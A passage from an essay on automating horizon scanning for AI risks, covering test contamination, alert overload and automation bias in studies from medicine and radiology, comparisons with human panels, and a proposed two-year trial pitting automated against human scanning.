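Checks for leaked knowledge can go wrong too. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* pointed out that its first figure listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, although Anthropic had released the model in October. Private tests help against memorised answers, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its main index on private questions or held-out answers. Such tests help less with questions about past events, since a model may have read about the event in the news even if it never saw the question. The safest evidence comes from alerts recorded before anybody knows the outcome.

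### Too many alerts and too little checking

The filter with 99% specificity in the earlier example would flag 3,267 articles a month, and 92% of them would be false alarms. Checking them all at half an hour each would take about ten full-time analysts.

Hospitals have already tried automated early warning. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined software that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The software gave staff many alerts to check, flagging 18% of patients, but still missed 67% of those who had sepsis.

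The opposite danger is that people trust the software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Horizon-scanning analysts may be even more vulnerable, because they rarely find out which alerts were correct.

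The people who receive the alerts may also trust them too much. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) reported that some practitioners feared decision-makers would settle for automated output because they believed it could predict the future, when it only extrapolated. Officials may then skip the discussion that turns a signal into a decision. Or they may ignore the alert, as they have ignored many human warnings.

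A team can guard against both problems by limiting alerts to the number its analysts have time to check, and by having analysts record their own judgement before they see the model's. It can also plant some false alerts each month and count how many the analysts reject. If the rejection rate falls, the analysts have probably stopped reading closely.

### Human scanners have many of the same faults

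A fair way to judge automated scans is to compare them with human panels, which also miss sources they cannot read and favour issues their members know. Experts who attend the same conferences share blind spots. The British health centre, which used no language model, raised about six false alarms for every important technology it caught.

A large advantage of automated systems is that teams can test them repeatedly. The land-use review took about a day and cost roughly $106 in model fees. At that price, a team could run the same documents through ten versions of its instructions and see which signals each version misses. Human panelists cannot forget an article and judge it afresh, and they would not agree to ten rounds.

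Repeated tests help only if they measure how many risks the system misses, which few published tests do. A fault in a widely used model also affects every team that relies on it, whereas one analyst's bad habits usually affect only one office. On present evidence, governments have good reason to automate much of the collecting and sorting, with checks on what gets rejected, but much less reason to let a model decide which new risks matter.

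### A trial of automated and human warning

A two-year trial could test an automated scan against a human one without the benefit of hindsight:

1. The organisers set the scope and write the scoring rules. These define an important development, including near misses, and how closely an alert must match it.
2. They recruit 12 analysts and randomly assign six to work with the automated system and six to work without it. Both teams get the same working hours and access to the same sources.
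3. Each team writes 20 alerts a month for a year. An alert names a development, who would be harmed, a deadline within 12 months and a probability.
4. The organisers seal each alert by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone edited it. They pass urgent alerts to people who can act and record what those people do.
5. Every month, independent readers check 500 randomly chosen documents that the automated system rejected, mixed with some planted signals.
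6. When the last deadline has passed, outsiders who have seen no alerts list the important developments. Other outsiders match the alerts to this list, after an editor has rewritten them in one style to hide which team they came from.

Over the year, readers would check 6,000 rejected documents. Of the two filters with 40% precision in the earlier example, they would expect to find about five missed signals from the one that passed on only the most obvious articles and fewer than one from the one with 90% sensitivity. That difference is enough for a rough judgment of the system. The planted signals would provide a second estimate and show whether the readers were paying attention.

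The outsiders' list would need about 100 developments. If one team catches 60% of them and the other 40%, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 21 points with a list of 40 and about 14 with a list of 100. One country may not see 100 important AI developments in two years, so several governments might have to share the trial or count smaller incidents.

The automated team should keep one copy of its system unchanged for the year and run an updated copy beside it. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a better result came from the method or from a new model released halfway through. The organisers should also report which developments only one team caught, because a weaker scan can still be worth keeping if it finds things the stronger one misses.

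Both teams should have to detect more risks than a very cheap method, such as listing the 20 AI risks that newspapers mentioned most often each month. If neither does, a government could save the cost of both.
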